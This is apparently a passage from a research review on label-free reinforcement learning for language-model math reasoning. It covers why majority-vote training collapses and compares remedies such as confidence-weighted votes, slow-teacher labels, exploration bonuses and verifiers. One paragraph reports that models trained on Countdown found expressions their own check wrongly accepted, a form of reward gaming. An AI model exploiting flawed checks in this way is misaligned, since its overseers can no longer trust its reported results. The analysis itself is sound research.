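He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base by majority vote on random subsets of DAPO-17k containing between 32 and 16,384 problems. Every run made 600 updates with 32 problems each, so the runs differed only in the number of distinct problems. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. The results for 32 and 512 problems were the same across three random seeds.

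This fits the team's idea that a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. A twofold difference seems too small to explain why one model still worked and the other was ruined, so there may be another cause. A small set can also stop providing a training signal. Training used each of the 32 problems 600 times, and the model's rollouts soon gave the same answer to nearly all of them, so most groups had equal rewards and no longer changed the model.

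This makes it fairly safe to train on a small test set. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, accuracy rose and then leveled off, and the model also improved on AIME 2024. But label-free training is attractive mainly because unlabeled questions are plentiful, and a method that is stable with only a hundred or so can't use that many.

Training settings also affect how long a run lasts before it collapses. Splitting each batch of 64 problems into 64 separate updates caused a collapse within 20 steps, because most of the updates used rollouts from an outdated version of the model. One update per batch was the most stable. More rollouts per problem make the vote steadier, but runs with 32 collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted for the whole pass through the data. He et al. attribute the earlier collapses to larger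 groups strengthening the push toward the majority answer.

### Collapse as a test of the model

He et al. define the Model Collapse Step as the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards in majority-vote training are correct, and they measured it for seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Models that collapsed later gained more on AIME 2024 from ordinary training with the true answers, so a short majority-vote run could help a team decide which model is worth training.

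The test takes little compute because harsh settings, such as the 64 separate updates, make models collapse quickly. The seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps and used 1.19 billion tokens in total, compared with 6.66 billion for ordinary training.

He and colleagues also say that the test needs no labels, but their formula compares every reward with the one the true answer would have given. A team without an answer key would need a substitute, such as the step at which nearly all rollouts agree. The correlation across the seven models may also mostly reflect a difference between two groups, since three collapsed between steps 14 and 22 and the other four between steps 112 and 195. A late collapse does not mean that a model is more capable, since Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed stable much longer than the larger Qwen3-4B-Base.

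### Better votes

Several methods aim to find a better label in the same rollouts. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SCOPE, which weights each vote by the model's confidence. SCOPE splits a response into steps at the blank lines, averages token confidence within each step, and then averages over the steps. Suppose three responses with a confidence of 10 give the answer 7, and two with a confidence of 16 give 12. The weighted totals are 30 and 32, so 12 becomes the label although 7 has more votes.

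SCOPE also divides the responses into subgroups. It sets each subgroup's label by a weighted vote over a new random sample drawn from all the responses. If one answer has a clear lead, every subgroup gets the same label. If the vote is close, different subgroups can get different labels, so the update doesn't push the whole group toward one answer.

SCOPE raised Qwen3-8B's average score on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500 to 62.2%, compared with 58.2% for TTRL. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the averages were 41.4% with SCOPE and 37.0% with TTRL. The confidence weights made the labels more accurate. For the smaller model, 25.4% of labels were correct with a plain vote, 29.6% with weights and a single group, and 30.7% with the full method.

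But better labels alone hardly helped. With the weights but no subgroups, the two models' AIME scores ranged from 0.5 points below TTRL to 1.2 points above it, while the full method gained 3.6 to 6.0 points. Much of SCOPE's advantage therefore seems to come from spreading the reward over several answers when the vote is close.

*CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, August 2026) also uses the similarity between solutions. It treats 64 rollouts as points in a network and connects two of them only if they give the same answer. A connection is stronger if the two solutions have similar wording and the model was confident in both. An iterative procedure then finds the set of rollouts most strongly connected to each other, and *CoRE* uses their answer as the label.

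The procedure starts with equal weight on every rollout, which favors the largest group. Without the confidence weights, n correct rollouts can beat a larger group of m wrong ones only if

average connection among the correct rollouts > (m − 1)/(n − 1) × average connection among the wrong ones

For 8 correct rollouts against 24 wrong ones, the connections among the correct ones would have to be about 3.3 times as strong. Similar wording alone can't produce that ratio, because with CoRE's settings the strength of a connection before the confidence weights ranges only from 0.55 to 1. But if the correct rollouts' average log-probability per token is about 0.31 higher, the confidence weights reduce the required ratio to just under 1. The weights also favor a wrong minority if the model is more confident in it, so CoRE depends on the model being more confident in correct answers than in wrong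 answers to the same question, and the evidence for that is mixed.

CoRE improved accuracy over the original models by an average of 21.7 points across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 20.4 for TTRL. (The 42 include the two hardest levels of MATH-500 as separate benchmarks.) It did best where the rollouts disagreed and a sizable minority were correct. It did worse than the plain vote in some cases, such as Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, where it scored 88.6% against 90.3%.

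CoRE also gives less weight to questions on which the rollouts don't form a coherent group. It applies this weight to the training loss, because GRPO would cancel a factor that multiplied every reward in a group. Plain TTRL lacks this safeguard against weak majorities.

Wang and colleagues, who separated a vote's bias from its sampling noise, use a similar idea in PC-Dr.DPO. Their method trains on pairs of responses, one that matches the majority answer and one that doesn't. When the vote on a question is weak, the method gives most of the weight to pairs in which the model already ranks the matching response higher. These pairs change the model least, so an uncertain label has less influence. A pair's weight is proportional to ν^(1/β), where ν is the model's probability of ranking the matching response higher and β is smaller for weaker votes. For two pairs with ν of 0.8 and 0.4, the weights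 are 67% and 33% when β is 1, but 94% and 6% when β is 0.25.

PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. It can't help when a large majority of the votes go to a wrong answer.

These results also provide little evidence about collapse. SCOPE and CoRE trained models on the test questions, and there are only 30 of these in AIME and 83 in AMC. He and colleagues' results suggest that training on sets this small should be fairly safe from collapse even with a plain majority vote.

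### A second view of the question

Co-rewarding, a method from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, tackles collapse more directly by taking the label from somewhere other than the rollouts it rewards. One variant rewords every question while keeping its mathematical content. The model answers each version eight times, and the majority answer to each becomes the label for the other. The model is then less likely to be rewarded for a habit that the wording triggers. But a model that answers 0 to every question would still get full reward, because it would also answer 0 to the reworded question.

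The other version takes the vote from a slowly changing copy of the model, called the teacher. The teacher answers each question eight times, and its majority answer is the label for the model in training. After every step, the software moves the teacher's weights slightly toward the model's:

new teacher = α × old teacher + (1 − α) × current model

As α rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training, the share of the current model mixed into the teacher at each step falls from 1% to 0.01%. After 300 steps, the original model's weights still make up about a fifth of the teacher's weighted average. If the model suddenly starts giving one answer to everything, the teacher's labels don't change immediately, so that answer earns less reward.

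Zhang, Zhu and colleagues compared majority voting with both versions and with a combination of the two. The table shows average accuracy on MATH-500, GSM8K, AMC and AIME 2024 after training on about 14,000 DAPO questions.

| Model | Majority vote | Rewritten questions | Slow teacher | Both | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 57.9 | 57.4 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.9 | 51.0 | 58.1 | 58.4 | 60.6 |
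| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 35.0 | 36.1 | 39.0 | 38.9 | 40.7 |

The rewritten questions prevented collapse on the easier MATH problems but not on DAPO. The slow teacher stayed stable on both. It also closed more than half of the gap between majority voting and the true answers in every case except Qwen3-8B-Base, where it closed nearly half.

Some of the benefit of rewriting comes from having more questions. After training on the MATH problems, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 58.6% with majority voting on the original questions, 59.8% with separate votes on the original and rewritten versions, and 60.3% when the label for each version came from the other. The method also relies on outside help, because a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rewrote the questions.

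The teacher needs no outside model, but its eight extra answers per question take more compute. It also has to keep learning. With a teacher that never changed, label accuracy stayed nearly flat, and Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 58.5% after DAPO training, compared with 61.3% when the teacher kept learning. With ordinary majority voting, label accuracy rose briefly and then fell almost to zero.

The slow teacher is the best-supported remedy that uses only the model's own answers, but it may only postpone the collapse. The DAPO runs lasted roughly 300 steps, or about three passes through the data, while He and colleagues' most stable majority-vote run failed after about four passes. The teacher also slowly absorbs whatever the model learns, including its mistakes. If the original model's majority answer is wrong, the method cannot detect the error.

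### Rewarding variety

Another approach is to reward responses that differ from the rest. EVOL-RL keeps the majority vote and adds a reward for novel reasoning. Wang and colleagues compared it with TTRL in experiments for their own competing method, SCOPE. With Qwen3-8B, EVOL-RL and TTRL both averaged 58.2% accuracy, with EVOL-RL scoring higher on AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500 and lower on AIME 2024. Average accuracy doesn't measure the variety that EVOL-RL aims to preserve.

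In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (November 2026) worked out how strong such a term has to be. They model a single question with a fixed set of possible answers, and they define "collapse" as one answer taking nearly all the probability. This differs from giving the same answer to every question, and it doesn't hurt accuracy if the answer is correct.

They find that the strength of the exploration term, c, has two boundaries. Below the lower one, the model always ends up concentrated on one answer. Above the upper one, it always stays spread out. In between, the result depends on where it starts. For a reward equal to the chance that another response agrees, and a term that pulls the model toward giving all n answers equal probability, the boundaries are

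lower: 1/n        upper: n / (4(n − 1))

With ten possible answers, the strength required to prevent collapse rises from 0.10 when all of them are equally likely to 0.28 once one has half the probability, so collapse is easiest to prevent early. For TTRL's majority reward with 16 rollouts, the corresponding values are 0.36 and 0.77, so a setting that works for one reward may fail for another.

The effect of a bonus for rare answers also depends on whether it is added before or after GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Suppose 15 of 16 rollouts agree, and every rollout gets a bonus of c × log(1/s), where s is its answer's share of the group. If the bonus is added before the division, the common answer earns 1 + 0.06c and the rare one 2.77c. The rare answer then gets a positive advantage only if c is above about 0.37, which matches Hwang and Hwang's general threshold of 1/log(G − 1) for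 a group of G. If the bonus is added after the division, the required strength is about two to three times as high. Raising the sampling temperature changes how fast the model concentrates on one answer but doesn't prevent it.

Hwang and Hwang tested the bonus by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500. When added before the division, the bonus prevented collapse and kept more correct answers among the samples, which raised the chance of getting at least one correct answer in 32 attempts. But single-response accuracy was lower than with plain TTRL. They also prove that exploration that treats all answers alike can't change which answer is most probable. Such exploration can keep a correct minority answer available, but something else is needed to identify it as correct.

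### Checks that don't depend on agreement

He and colleagues tested one such check on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the numbers 3, 7, 8 and 25 can make 74, as 25 × 3 + 7 − 8. Finding the expression may take many attempts, but checking it takes three calculations. The model wrote an expression, then followed a second prompt to check the numbers and the result. Its verdict was the reward.

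Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on 4,000 puzzles, both reached higher accuracy on new puzzles than with a confidence reward. Around step 200, the share of correct rewards dropped as the models found expressions that the check wrongly accepted. It then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the models kept getting better at the puzzles. This recovery is the opposite of what happens in a majority-vote collapse.

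The quality of the check depended on how well the model followed instructions. Qwen3-1.7B-Base succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B succeeded with both and improved from just above 60% to more than 80%.

The model received no outside information here. The reward worked because checking the arithmetic tests whether the expression equals the target, which a vote ignores. Countdown is an unusually favorable case because a short program could do the same check without errors. The result doesn't show that a model can judge its own answer to a problem that is as hard to check as to solve.

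An external verifier offers a stronger guarantee. In JURY-RL, a method from April 2026, the majority vote selects an answer and a formal verifier accepts or rejects it. Agreement alone no longer earns the reward, which breaks the loop in which a popular error reinforces itself. However, the verifier checks only a formal translation of the question, so a mistranslation could still let a wrong answer through. When the majority is wrong, the verifier can reject its answer but can't supply the correct one.

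Other tasks allow similar checks. For integration, a program can test a proposed formula numerically at a few points, and for code it can run tests, as He and colleagues mention. The labeled judge that Esmaeilkhani and Latecki added to their vote also supplied information that the rollouts lacked, but it required the labels that these methods are supposed to avoid.

The evidence for nearly all of these remedies comes only from tasks with short or mechanically checkable answers. Weighted votes, rewritten questions and formal verifiers all need an answer that software can extract or a claim that it can prove, and a reply about hypertension contains neither. The slow teacher would be easier to adapt, since Compute as Teacher already uses a frozen copy of the model to write its pseudo-references. Updating that copy slowly might improve the criteria during training, but the criteria would still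 lack any important warning that both models omit.
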